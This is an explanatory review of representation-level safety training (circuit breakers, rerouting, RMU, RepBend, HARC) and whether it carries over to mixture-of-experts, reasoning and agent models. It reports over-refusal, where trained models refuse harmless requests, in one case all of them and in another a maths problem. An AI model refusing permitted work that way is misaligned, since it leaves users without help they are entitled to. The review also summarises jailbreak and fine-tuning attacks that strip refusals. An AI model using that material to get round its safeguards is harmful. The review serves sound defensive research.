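# Whether representation-level safety training scales to frontier reasoning models and agents

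## What representation-level safety training is

Representation-level safety training is a family of methods that make a large language model safer by changing the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Ordinary safety training rewards or penalises the text a model produces, whereas these methods act on the model's internal state, with the aim of making a harmful answer break down while it is still forming. The best-known version comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which reported that it sharply cut the harmful output of two small chat models while leaving them nearly as useful. The method is named after the electrical safety switch, and "circuit breaker" now refers to methods that interrupt harmful generation from inside the model.

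### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which updates it using the tokens that came before. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or representation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta used throughout this literature, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 rounds.

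The model computes new, temporary hidden states for each text, whereas only training changes its weights. The weights, or parameters, are the strengths of the connections inside the network, and the "8B" in the model's name means it has eight billion of them.

Researchers partly know what the numbers in hidden states represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard account for image models, in which early layers respond to edges and simple shapes and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. For language, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) surveys studies that used very simple classifiers to recover parts of speech, names and sentence structure from hidden states. These classifiers, called probes, read a property, such as whether a passage is harmful, without changing the model. The survey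 distinguishes such reading from control, which alters the hidden states to change what the model does.

How well a model can be controlled through its hidden states depends on how neatly it stores its concepts. Bartoszcze and colleagues find good evidence that some concepts correspond to a single direction in the space of hidden states, but much weaker evidence that all of them do. For instance, models that follow a board game seem to encode the position in a more tangled way. They warn that an intervention aimed at one concept may disturb others. Safety training can probably work even if concepts aren't stored perfectly neatly, but it needs harmful and harmless text to produce hidden states distinct enough that training can change one group and leave the other mostly unchanged.

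### Refusal training and what it leaves in place

A language model is first pre-trained to predict large amounts of text. The resulting base model often answers harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two base models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Llama-2-7B gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases and Gemma-7B in 85.4%.

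Developers then fine-tune the base model, training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it writes its own answers, and training reinforces the ones human raters prefer. Refusal training, the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline, works well on plain requests. On the same 330 instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B produced no harmful output, and the tuned Gemma-7B produced harmful output in 2.1% of cases.

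But a model can learn to decline without losing the ability to comply. Qi and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much of the safety lay in those opening words, they made the base models, which had no safety training, start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies dropped from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had learned from ordinary text that such an apology rarely precedes a set of instructions. A developer can therefore get most of the visible benefit of safety training by changing little beyond the first few tokens.

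Refusal training seems to take this shortcut. Qi and colleagues measured how far the next-token probabilities of the tuned and base models diverged along harmful answers. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They attribute this to the training data. People who write sample answers don't write ones that begin by helping with a crime and then turn into a refusal, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to refuse partway through a harmful reply. Reinforcement learning has the same gap, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful reply for training to penalise. The model learns to open with a refusal, but the knowledge and skill needed for a harmful answer stay in its weights.

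This matters whenever something disrupts the habit of opening with a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that once a reply had got past its opening without a refusal, the likelihood of harmful content rose from near zero to more than half. Later work suggests that the problem has persisted. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still describes most safety training as resting on the first few tokens of the reply. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models after fine-tuning on harmful material.

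One response is to extend refusal training further into the reply. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which the reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, which improved robustness against several common exploits. Representation-level training instead tries to degrade the harmful answer itself.

### What it means to train on hidden states

All training of this kind reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the trainer wants. In refusal training, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the desired output text. Representation-level training instead computes the loss from the model's hidden states. The trainer runs the same passage through the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original, then compares their hidden states at chosen layers.

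This training requires two sets of text. The harmful set holds examples whose hidden states should change. It is called the forget set in work on unlearning, which is training meant to suppress a body of knowledge. The retain set holds examples whose hidden states should stay the same. Zou and colleagues built their harmful set by having a model without safeguards write dangerous requests and answers in many categories. Their retain set contained ordinary instructional conversations and harmless questions that sound alarming. For Llama-3, they also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing as usual and the new mechanism would act only if refusal failed.

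Two losses dominate the literature. Representation rerouting (RR), the main circuit-breaker method, changes the model's hidden states on harmful text until they point in a direction unrelated to the original one. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the hidden states on hazardous text toward a random vector to make the model lose a field of knowledge, such as dangerous biology. Both methods give the model's later layers hidden states they cannot use, so a harmful answer tends to become incoherent. The methods need little training by the standards of the field. Zou and colleagues trained each model for 150 steps, which took about twenty minutes on a single graphics processor.

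The main attraction is that the trainer doesn't have to foresee how someone will ask for harmful content. Zou and colleagues argue that the internal state behind a harmful answer does not depend on the wording that elicited it, so the training data only has to cover the harmful outputs. Their experiments qualify this somewhat. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in the other categories depended largely on how similar these were to the training examples, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalised less well than training on a broad one such as illegal activities. A dangerous output unlike anything in the harmful training set may therefore not trigger the circuit breaker.

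### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers judge these methods mainly by two numbers. One is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the harmful output, as scored by a stated judge, usually another language model. Qi and colleagues call the corresponding share without an adversary the harmfulness rate. Zou and colleagues used the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, and checked its results by hand. Rerouting lowered the average rate across their test conditions, one of which involved no attack, from 76.7% to 9.8% on the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

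Such figures depend on the requests, the judge and the attacks tested, so rates from different papers can rarely be compared directly. An average can also hide a model's weakness to one attack, which a determined adversary would choose. The most effective attack on the rerouted Mistral model still succeeded in 23.3% of attempts.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model fails to answer. It needs to be reported alongside the attack success rate, because a model that answered every request with gibberish would score perfectly against attacks. Zou and colleagues measured it on 500 non-toxic requests from real ChatGPT conversations, and they checked the rerouted models for garbled text as well as the usual refusal phrases. The rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and nearly tripled on Llama-3, from 2.2% to 6.2%. Both rates were still well below the 20.6% for Claude 3 Opus,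 a leading commercial model of the time, on the same requests.

### Four kinds of system

Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are dense models, which means they use every parameter to process every token.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides part of each layer into many subnetworks, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to a few of them. *CoME* (2026), a paper on agents that operate mobile phones, explains that this lets the total number of parameters grow while the computation stays manageable. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. When the DeepSeek chatbot, which runs on an MoE model, writes a pancake recipe, the word "butter" and the number of grams may pass through different experts.

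A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers that it is a sugar cube. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, then answers that it is the coffee bean. A distilled reasoning model is a smaller model that has acquired some of this skill by fine-tuning on a larger model's traces.

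A tool-using agent is a model connected to software it can act through, such as a web browser, a file system or a payment form. If a user asks it to book a cheap train ticket for Friday, it searches, reads the results, picks a train and fills in the form. Each action is a tool call, which the model writes as text and other software carries out. The full sequence of instructions, calls and results is the agent's trajectory.

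These descriptions overlap. Dense and mixture-of-experts are architectures, while reasoning and tool use are behaviors, so a single mixture-of-experts model can reason for thousands of tokens and then use tools.

### The question

The founding results came mostly from single-turn chat (one request and one reply) with dense models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Zou and colleagues also ran smaller tests on images and function calls, with models of the same size. They wrote that their approach could find and remap the relevant hidden states in "virtually any neural network architecture", but they limited their conclusion about robustness to single-turn conversations. The question here is whether the broader claim holds for current systems, which differ from the tested ones in architecture, output length and ability to act.

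Each difference could matter. In a mixture-of-experts model, the hidden states depend on which experts the router picks, and a loss designed for dense models does not account for that choice. A reasoning model may work out something dangerous in its trace long before the final answer, in exploratory prose that looks little like the finished answers in a typical harmful set. An agent may cause harm with a short, ordinary-looking command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same model does as a chatbot, and that some harmful tasks break down into individually benign steps.

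Researchers could take three views on whether the method carries over to frontier reasoning models and agents. The first is that it does, because all of these systems still compute hidden states and a harmful output has to pass through them. The second is that it carries over only after redesign, with losses that account for routing and training examples drawn from reasoning traces and tool calls. The third is that other tools should replace it, such as probes that monitor hidden states without altering them, or filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

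## How the rerouting and misdirection losses work

Representation rerouting and representation misdirection both combine a loss on the harmful set with a loss on the retain set. Rerouting can move each harmful state to any position at right angles to its original one, while misdirection moves every harmful state to the same arbitrary point. This difference affects how easily the training succeeds and how the model behaves afterwards.

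### Rerouting step by step

A frozen copy of the chat model provides the original hidden states. Training changes only the adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a second copy.

The adapters follow a recipe from *LoRA* by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), whose title stands for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the hidden state as it passes through a layer. LoRA leaves each matrix W₀ as it is and adds a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

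W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction needs only about 131,000, less than 1% as many, but it can act along only 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues reasoned that fine-tuning seldom needs more, and they found that one or two could suffice even for GPT-3. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

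Zou and colleagues put adapters on all the weight matrices in layers 0 to 20. They preferred adapters to changing the weights directly because training was more stable and preserved more of the model's normal behavior. In Llama-3-8B, the last eleven layers keep their original weights, but their output still changes because they receive hidden states unlike any they were trained on.

At each training step, the trainer draws a batch of passages from each set and records both copies' hidden states at layers 10 and 20. Call the frozen copy's state for a given token h₀ and the trained copy's state h. The loss on harmful text is

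rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h₀)), where cos(h, h₀) = (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the loss stops falling once the new state is at a right angle to the original. The trainer applies this loss to the tokens of both the request and the answer.

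On the retain set, the loss is the straight-line distance between the two states, known as the L2 distance:

retain loss = ‖h − h₀‖

The trainer then adds the two losses, with weights that change over the course of training:

total loss = c_s × rerouting loss + c_r × retain loss, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α sets the overall strength. Zou and colleagues set α to 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral. Over Llama-3's 150 training steps, the two weights are 9.97 and 0.03 at the first step, 7.5 and 2.5 at the halfway point, and 5 and 5 at the end.

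This schedule suits the start of training, when the two copies are identical because LoRA initializes B to zero. The rerouting loss is then at its maximum of 1 and the retain loss is zero. The retain loss has nothing to correct until rerouting starts to disturb the model's representations of ordinary text. Even with equal weights at the end, the two losses may not have equal influence, because the cosine can't exceed 1 but the distance has no upper limit.

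Zou and colleagues chose some of these settings by testing candidates on a validation set. For a model that also processes images, they used layer 16 alone, with adapters only in layers 14 to 16. The method doesn't include a rule for finding the right layers, so a developer with a much deeper model would probably have to search again.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the frozen model's state for some harmful token is (3, 4). The length, or norm, of that state is 5.

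If training moves the state to (4, 3), the product h · h₀ is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Both states have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25. The state has hardly turned, and the rerouting loss is 0.96.

If training moves the state to (4, −3) instead, its dot product with the original state, (3, 4), is 12 − 12 = 0, so the loss is 0. The state (40, −30) also gives a loss of 0, although it is ten times as long. The rerouting loss therefore depends on the state's direction but not its norm. The opposite state, (−3, −4), gives a loss of 0 too, because its cosine is −1 and ReLU turns negative values into 0.

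The retain loss is stricter because it penalizes changes to either the direction or the length of the original state on ordinary text. If (3, 4) were the original state of a harmless token, moving it to (6, 8) would leave the cosine at 1 but give a retain loss of 5.

When a state has two numbers, only one line lies at right angles to it. With 4,096 numbers, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles, and any of them satisfies the rerouting loss. A model could even satisfy it by turning all harmful states through the same right angle, so that (3, 4) became (4, −3) and (1, 2) became (2, −1). This would preserve all the differences between harmful passages in a new arrangement. The loss therefore guarantees only that a state has moved away from where it was. The harmful answer breaks down if the later layers can't use the new state, which has to be tested by experiment.

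### Misdirection toward a single point

Misdirection came first, in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks, along with an unlearning method to lower a model's score on them. In the first version of the method, called CUT, the researchers gave the frozen model one prompt describing it as a novice in a hazardous subject and another describing it as an expert, then subtracted the expert hidden state from the novice one. Training moved the hidden states on hazardous text in the resulting direction. According to the project's notes, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the team simplified CUT into what is now RMU on 23 April 2024, with similar performance.

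RMU aims at a random vector instead. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

RMU loss = ‖h − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α‖h − h₀‖² on retained text

Here u is a random unit vector, c sets the target's length, and α is the weight on the retain term. The trainer draws u once before fine-tuning and keeps it constant, as the LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains.

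To compare the two methods, suppose that the RMU target c·u is (8, 6) and the original state is again (3, 4).

| New state | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss | RMU loss on hazardous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 25 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| (40, −30) | 0 | 0 | 2,320 |
| (8, 6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

The two losses can give very different values for the same state. A state can have a low rerouting loss while being far from the RMU target, and a state exactly on the RMU target can still have a high rerouting loss if it points nearly the same way as the original state.

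The second kind of disagreement is much less likely in a real model, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly always close to perpendicular to any given direction. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that, with 4,096 numbers per token, implies a probability of almost 99% that the cosine lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, which isn't quite true of RMU because the numbers in u are all between 0 and 1. Still, RMU will often turn a state about as far as rerouting does, and it also gives the state a fixed destination and a fixed length.

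Because the destination is fixed, every token of every hazardous passage ends up with nearly the same hidden state at the chosen layer if training works perfectly. The layers above then have almost no information about the passage's content. Dang and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that under this assumption the model's next-token scores become partly random, which lowers its confidence and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) also tests a variant that adds random noise to the original state, so that different passages needn't end up with nearly the same state.

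Fixing the target's length at c causes trouble in training because hidden states tend to have different norms at different layers. Dang and colleagues (2024) found that RMU fails to converge when the norm of the states on hazardous text exceeds c, which made it less effective in the middle and later layers. Deeper layers were also less sensitive to noise, so they needed a larger disturbance to produce the same randomness in the output. Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length for each passage in proportion to the norm of its original state. Rerouting avoids the problem because its loss doesn't depend on the norm.

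### What mattered in the recipe

Zou and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of the method at a time to see how much it contributes. They compared the versions on average attack success over six test conditions and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational ability.

On Llama-3-8B, the RMU-style loss failed to converge, while rerouting reduced average attack success to 2.5%. The mismatch in norms just described may be the reason, since the researchers applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and noted that the length of the random target needed extensive tuning. On Mistral-7B, the RMU-style loss converged and gave lower attack success than rerouting (2.8% against 7.0%), but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). The ablations therefore favour rerouting for ease of training and preserving ability, but they don't show that it always gives more protection.

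The researchers also tried drawing a new random target at every step. On Llama-3-8B, this worked when the vector's entries were all positive, though less well than rerouting, and failed when they were centred on zero. This is probably because two random vectors with entries between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, so successive targets point in broadly the same direction. Vectors centred on zero point in unrelated directions and cancel out over many steps. Dang and colleagues (2026) observed such cancellation on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, when they added a random vector to each original state. With a fixed vector, the cosine between the old and new states fell to 0.11, but with a new vector at each step it stayed at 0.98, and the model forgot almost nothing.

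Llama-3 already refuses most dangerous requests, so when it reads one, its hidden states may largely reflect the refusal it is about to give. Rerouting those states would damage the refusal and leave the harmful answer intact. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from some training examples and kept only the harmful response, so that the model processed dangerous text without first preparing to refuse. In an ablation, this change reduced average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5% without a meaningful loss of ability.

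The other ablation removed the refusals from the retain set. This made the model harder to attack, with an average success rate of 0.6%, but its MT-Bench score fell below the 8.0 that the full recipe preserved, so comparing the models on attack success alone would favor the worse one.

### What changes inside the model

To check that training had the intended effect, Zou and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers on the opening words of a harmful answer and compared the hidden states token by token. The two models hardly differed at layer 5, as expected, because the rerouting loss applied only at layers 10 and 20. From layer 10 onward, the cosine between their states changed sharply during the opening words, before either model had generated any text.

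The norms also often rose sharply, although the rerouting loss does not reward this. In one example they grew at layer 20 but not much at layer 10. On Mistral-7B, a less explicit opening set off the circuit breaker only after the model had begun to write. In that case the cosines fell slightly, while the norms in the later layers rose greatly.

One possible explanation is that training can lower the cosine either by removing the original state or by keeping it and adding something much larger at right angles. In the two-number example, adding (40, −30) to (3, 4) gives (43, −26), whose cosine with the original is only about 0.1, even though all of the original state is still there. Dang and colleagues (2026) similarly describe misdirection as flooding the model's internal state with noise that obscures the relevant knowledge. They accept that their versions of it may mask knowledge without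 erasing it.

Li and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest form of masking. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of models treated with CUT, the predecessor of RMU, and the probes' accuracy on the hazardous questions was only slightly better than chance. Linear probes are simple, though, and could have missed more complicated traces of the knowledge.

Zou and colleagues suggest that a probe could detect from the change in hidden states when a circuit breaker has been activated, stop the output, and show the user a clear message instead of garbled text.

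### Side effects of the target

*Beyond forgetting* shows that the choice of target vector can matter a great deal in misdirection, which means the method can do more than disrupt hazardous text. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the random vector with one that represented a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. To find it, they trained a probe to tell two contrasting sets of prompts apart and used the probe's weights as the direction. They then trained the model to add this vector to its hidden states on hazardous text while preserving its states on ordinary encyclopedia text.

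When the target was a vector for a concept such as truthfulness, instead of a random one, the models unlearned the hazardous knowledge about as well, but their behavior on unrelated tasks also changed. A truthfulness vector raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%. A positive-sentiment vector lowered the share of negative reviews that the model labelled correctly from 82.5% to 43.9%.

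The most striking result came from a refusal vector on Llama-3-8B:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Random vector | 34.0% | 62.7% | 4.8% |
| Refusal vector | 31.8% | 62.5% | 100.0% |

The two trained models score nearly the same on the standard unlearning tests, yet one of them refuses everything. Multiple-choice scores alone therefore don't establish that a model is still usable.

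Random targets usually had small side effects, but after training with one, Mistral-7B failed to give a valid label for 93.2% of positive reviews. The original model had given a valid label for every positive review. The random target also had little of its intended effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model with stronger reasoning, where accuracy on the hazardous questions fell only from 64.4% to 58.8%. This may reflect the training settings more than the model, but it is a reason not to assume that settings tuned on one 7-billion-parameter model will work on another.

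These experiments tested misdirection, so they don't show that rerouting has the same side effects. As future work on rerouting, Zou and colleagues proposed sending harmful states toward a refusal direction, which might make the model refuse clearly instead of producing nonsense. The Llama-3-8B result suggests that this change could make the model refuse harmless requests too. A retain set with many harmless requests, like the one Zou and colleagues used, might prevent that. The 2026 experiments used encyclopedia text instead, which gave the model no examples of requests it should still answer.

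A related criticism is that random targets are chosen without regard to what hazardous and harmless passages have in common. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that training should change particular features, because hazardous and harmless knowledge can overlap inside the model. Li and colleagues ran into this overlap when they applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, which kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

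### What the recipe assumes

The recipe makes several assumptions that are reasonable for small chat models but may not hold for the systems that followed.

Representation-level safety training assumes that the path of computation is fixed. This holds in a dense model, where training changes the numbers in the matrices but not which matrices a token passes through. It may not hold in a mixture-of-experts model, because the router can send tokens to different experts after the change.

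The recipe also assumes that harm is visible in the training text. The trainer labels whole passages, and the rerouting loss applies to every token in a harmful one, including the ordinary words. This works if the passage produces hidden states that differ from those on harmless text. If a harmful example looks almost the same as a harmless one, as a command to delete a file might, the two losses pull similar states in opposite directions. Context may distinguish the two examples, but only if the training data includes it and the model represents the difference.

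The method also assumes short outputs. In single-turn chat, a circuit breaker has to activate only once, fairly early, to spoil the answer, but dangerous steps in a long reasoning trace may be scattered among harmless ones. The original experiments don't show whether the mechanism would activate at the right point in such a trace, or whether a model that had become incoherent could recover and continue.

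The retain loss protects a skill only if the retain set includes text that uses that skill or a similar one, so the set has to cover everything the developer wants to keep. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmless function calls to the retain set when they extended their method to function calls. For a reasoning model, the set would presumably also need long, harmless reasoning traces.

Choosing retain text close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous material is harder. Li and colleagues collected retain sets of harmless biology and computer security text to protect those subjects, but CUT worked better with general encyclopedia text. Training on material so close to the hazardous set tended to bring back the knowledge they were trying to remove.

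## The case that the method carries over

The optimistic view is based on an argument that Zou and colleagues, of Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, made alongside their 2024 results. They argued that every language model has to form a harmful answer internally before it can write one. If they are right, a model's size and design should have little effect on whether the method works.

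### The argument for generality

Zou and colleagues contrast their method with adversarial training, in which developers collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. Developers then have to anticipate attacks, and people keep inventing new ones. Rerouting avoids this problem if, as Zou and colleagues claim, the hidden states behind a harmful answer don't depend on the attack that elicited it. Harmful outputs should also be easier to list than the inputs that might produce them.

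They also point out that a model generates text in many steps, so an attacker has to keep control throughout, and each step is another chance to interrupt. Suppose a circuit breaker had an independent 1% chance of activating at each token of a harmful answer. The answer would then have a 37% chance of reaching 100 tokens and a 5% chance of reaching 300. If that independence held, a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens should be easier to protect than a chat model. But if an attack leads to hidden states that fail to trigger the circuit breaker at one token, the same is probably true at the next, and the extra length helps much less.

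Zou and colleagues' broadest claim is that their method applies to "virtually any neural network architecture". Every neural network computes internal states that a loss can change, but changing them won't necessarily stop the harm and leave everything else intact. Bartoszcze and colleagues are more doubtful because models may store some concepts in tangled, nonlinear ways. They conclude that a single general intervention may not be possible, and that settings found for one problem may not suit another.

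### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues compared models trained with rerouting to the original models and to R2D2, a Mistral-based model that was adversarially trained against one attack as part of the earlier HarmBench work.

| Model | Average attack success | MT-Bench score | Harmless WildChat requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | 31.7% | 6.00 | 10.6% |
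| Mistral-7B, rerouted | 9.8% | 7.53 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouted | 3.8% | 8.00 | 6.2% |

The attack used in adversarial training succeeded in 7.8% of attempts on the adversarially trained model, slightly less than the 11.2% on the rerouted Mistral. But a different attack succeeded in 68.7% of attempts on the adversarially trained model, while no attack exceeded 23.3% on the rerouted one. This is what one would expect if rerouting acts on the harmful output and adversarial training acts on the attack. Rerouting's protection also held in tests in six languages other than English, including Thai and Guarani.

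Rerouting lowered MT-Bench scores by less than 1%. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3. Scores on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell more, by about two points on both models. Scores on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, rose slightly on Mistral and hardly changed on Llama-3. The GSM8K result is mildly encouraging for reasoning models, although school mathematics problems need far less working than the tasks such models are built for.

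The WildChat column shows results from the over-refusal test described earlier, which uses real ChatGPT conversations. Out of 500 requests, rerouting added 7 refusals on Mistral and 20 on Llama-3, a small increase in absolute terms.

### Images and unfamiliar kinds of harm

Zou and colleagues also applied rerouting to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which accepts images as well as text. They froze the image encoder, which converts a picture into numbers the language model can use, and trained only the language model, alternating between text and image examples. They then gave the model 133 harmful requests that each referred to an image and judged the replies by hand.

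The original model complied with 77.4% of the harmful requests, and with 91.0% when given adversarial images. Rerouting lowered these rates to 2.3% and 14.3%. With a written instruction to refuse harmful requests instead, the model complied with 12.0% of requests without adversarial images and 96.2% with them. Rerouting changed scores on two tests of ordinary image understanding by half a point or less. *TraceRouter* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, later reported a safety score of 97.3 for circuit breakers on another image-capable model, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

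These results support the claim of attack-independence, because rerouting still disrupted most of the harmful replies when the adversarial signal came through an image. They are weaker evidence that the method carries over to other architectures, because the component that wrote the replies was still a dense 7-billion-parameter language model, and the paper's function-calling experiment used the dense Llama-3-8B.

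In the test across six harm categories, Llama-3's protection outside the training category depended largely on how close the two categories were, whereas the researchers found Mistral's fairly robust to a change of category. So a developer has to account for the variety of harms, though perhaps not the variety of attacks. This could be harder for a frontier model, which may be capable of dangerous outputs that nobody thought to include in the harmful set.

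Zou and colleagues showed that one recipe, with small adjustments, protected two dense models and an image-capable relative of one of them in single-turn conversations. It was an inference that the recipe would also work on larger models, other model families and much longer outputs. Later researchers have tested it on larger models and other model families.

### Repeating the 2024 tests

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, tested the rerouted models that Zou and colleagues had released. Across eight attack benchmarks, rerouting lowered average attack success from 60.6% to 11.7% on Mistral and from 34.0% to 8.0% on Llama-3. Each model's average score on eight ability benchmarks fell by less than one point. A separate team using different tests therefore found much the same benefit as Zou and colleagues had, with a similarly small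 loss of ability.

*AnchorRep* (2026) gives some reason for caution about the ability scores. On MT-Bench, the released Llama-3 model scored 7.20 and the original scored 6.44, an odd gain for safety training. A model retrained from the official recipe lost 0.18 points, and the paper does not explain the difference. It used Llama-3-8B itself as the judge, so its scores aren't comparable with those of Zou and colleagues. The retrained model's loss of nearly 3% is still modest.

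The over-refusal result held up less well. Yousefpour and colleagues tested the models on benign prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, which resemble harmful ones in form. The original Llama-3 answered 92.0% of them and the rerouted version only 52.4%. On Mistral the rate fell from 100% to 82.0%. Yet on XSTest, another set of harmless questions that sound alarming, neither model's rate fell by as much as one percentage point.

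This is likely because Zou and colleagues had put XSTest in their retain set. Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own rerouted Llama-3 on data drawn partly from WildJailbreak, and it answered 89.2% of the benign WildJailbreak requests, while average attack success was still only 8.6%. Developers therefore seem able to fix excess refusals for any kind of harmless request they think to include in training. The 6.2% measured on WildChat reflects everyday use and could badly understate the problem for people such as security researchers, whose ordinary work sounds dangerous.

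### Whether harm looks the same inside the model

The argument depends on the hidden states behind a harmful answer looking alike whichever attack produced it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HARC* on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average hidden states over the first 32 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. They found a refusal direction in a similar way, by comparing refusals with harmful replies.

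For two of the three attacks studied, the model's internal states during the reply clustered with those of ordinary harmful replies, even when the model had shown no sign of representing the request itself as harmful. This supports training on the harmful output, since a harmfulness signal can be present there when it is missing from the request. For the third attack, the states moved only part of the way towards the harmful cluster. Attack-independence therefore looks like a good approximation with exceptions, and a loss that relies on a harmfulness signal may work less well where that signal is weak.

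There is a little evidence that the signal persists in larger models. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In both models, attacks suppressed one group of heads linked to refusal, while another group continued to respond to harmful content. In the 8B model, 21 heads were suppressed and 17 continued to respond, compared with 62 and 83 in the 70B model. Larger models might therefore have more robust internal signals of harm, but the analysis of the 70B model used only 40 successful attacks.

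### Successor losses

Two successors to rerouting also train on hidden states but move them somewhere different. RepBend, by Yousefpour and colleagues, pushes the hidden states on harmful text as far as possible from the original ones, measured by distance instead of angle, and keeps the states on safe text close to the originals. It also draws the states on different unsafe requests towards each other, so that the model refuses consistently, and preserves the model's output probabilities on harmless text. Average attack success fell to 3.2% on Mistral and 3.1% on Llama-3, lower than for rerouting in the same tests.

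Those numbers depend heavily on the settings. When Chua and colleagues reimplemented RepBend, it refused 87.8% of XSTest's harmless questions on Llama-3.1-8B and all of them on Qwen-2.5-7B. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported that their Llama-3 version answered 84.1% of them, though they acknowledge that the method can be sensitive to the weights on its loss terms. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), which proposes another loss of this kind, includes an example of RepBend refusing a GSM8K math problem. In one of that paper's test configurations, circuit breakers lowered attack success on HarmBench only from 78% to 51%, and RepBend to 34%.

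HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, trains the model so that signs of harm and refusal appear together. For a harmful request, its main loss is

coupling loss = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the hidden state's cosine with the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is its cosine with the refusal direction, each measured at its own token near the end of the request. On harmful requests, the loss adds up how far each cosine falls below 0.5. If p_harm is 0.4 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and most of it comes from the low refusal cosine. On harmless requests, the loss penalizes any positive value of either cosine. HARC applies the same rule to the opening of the reply.

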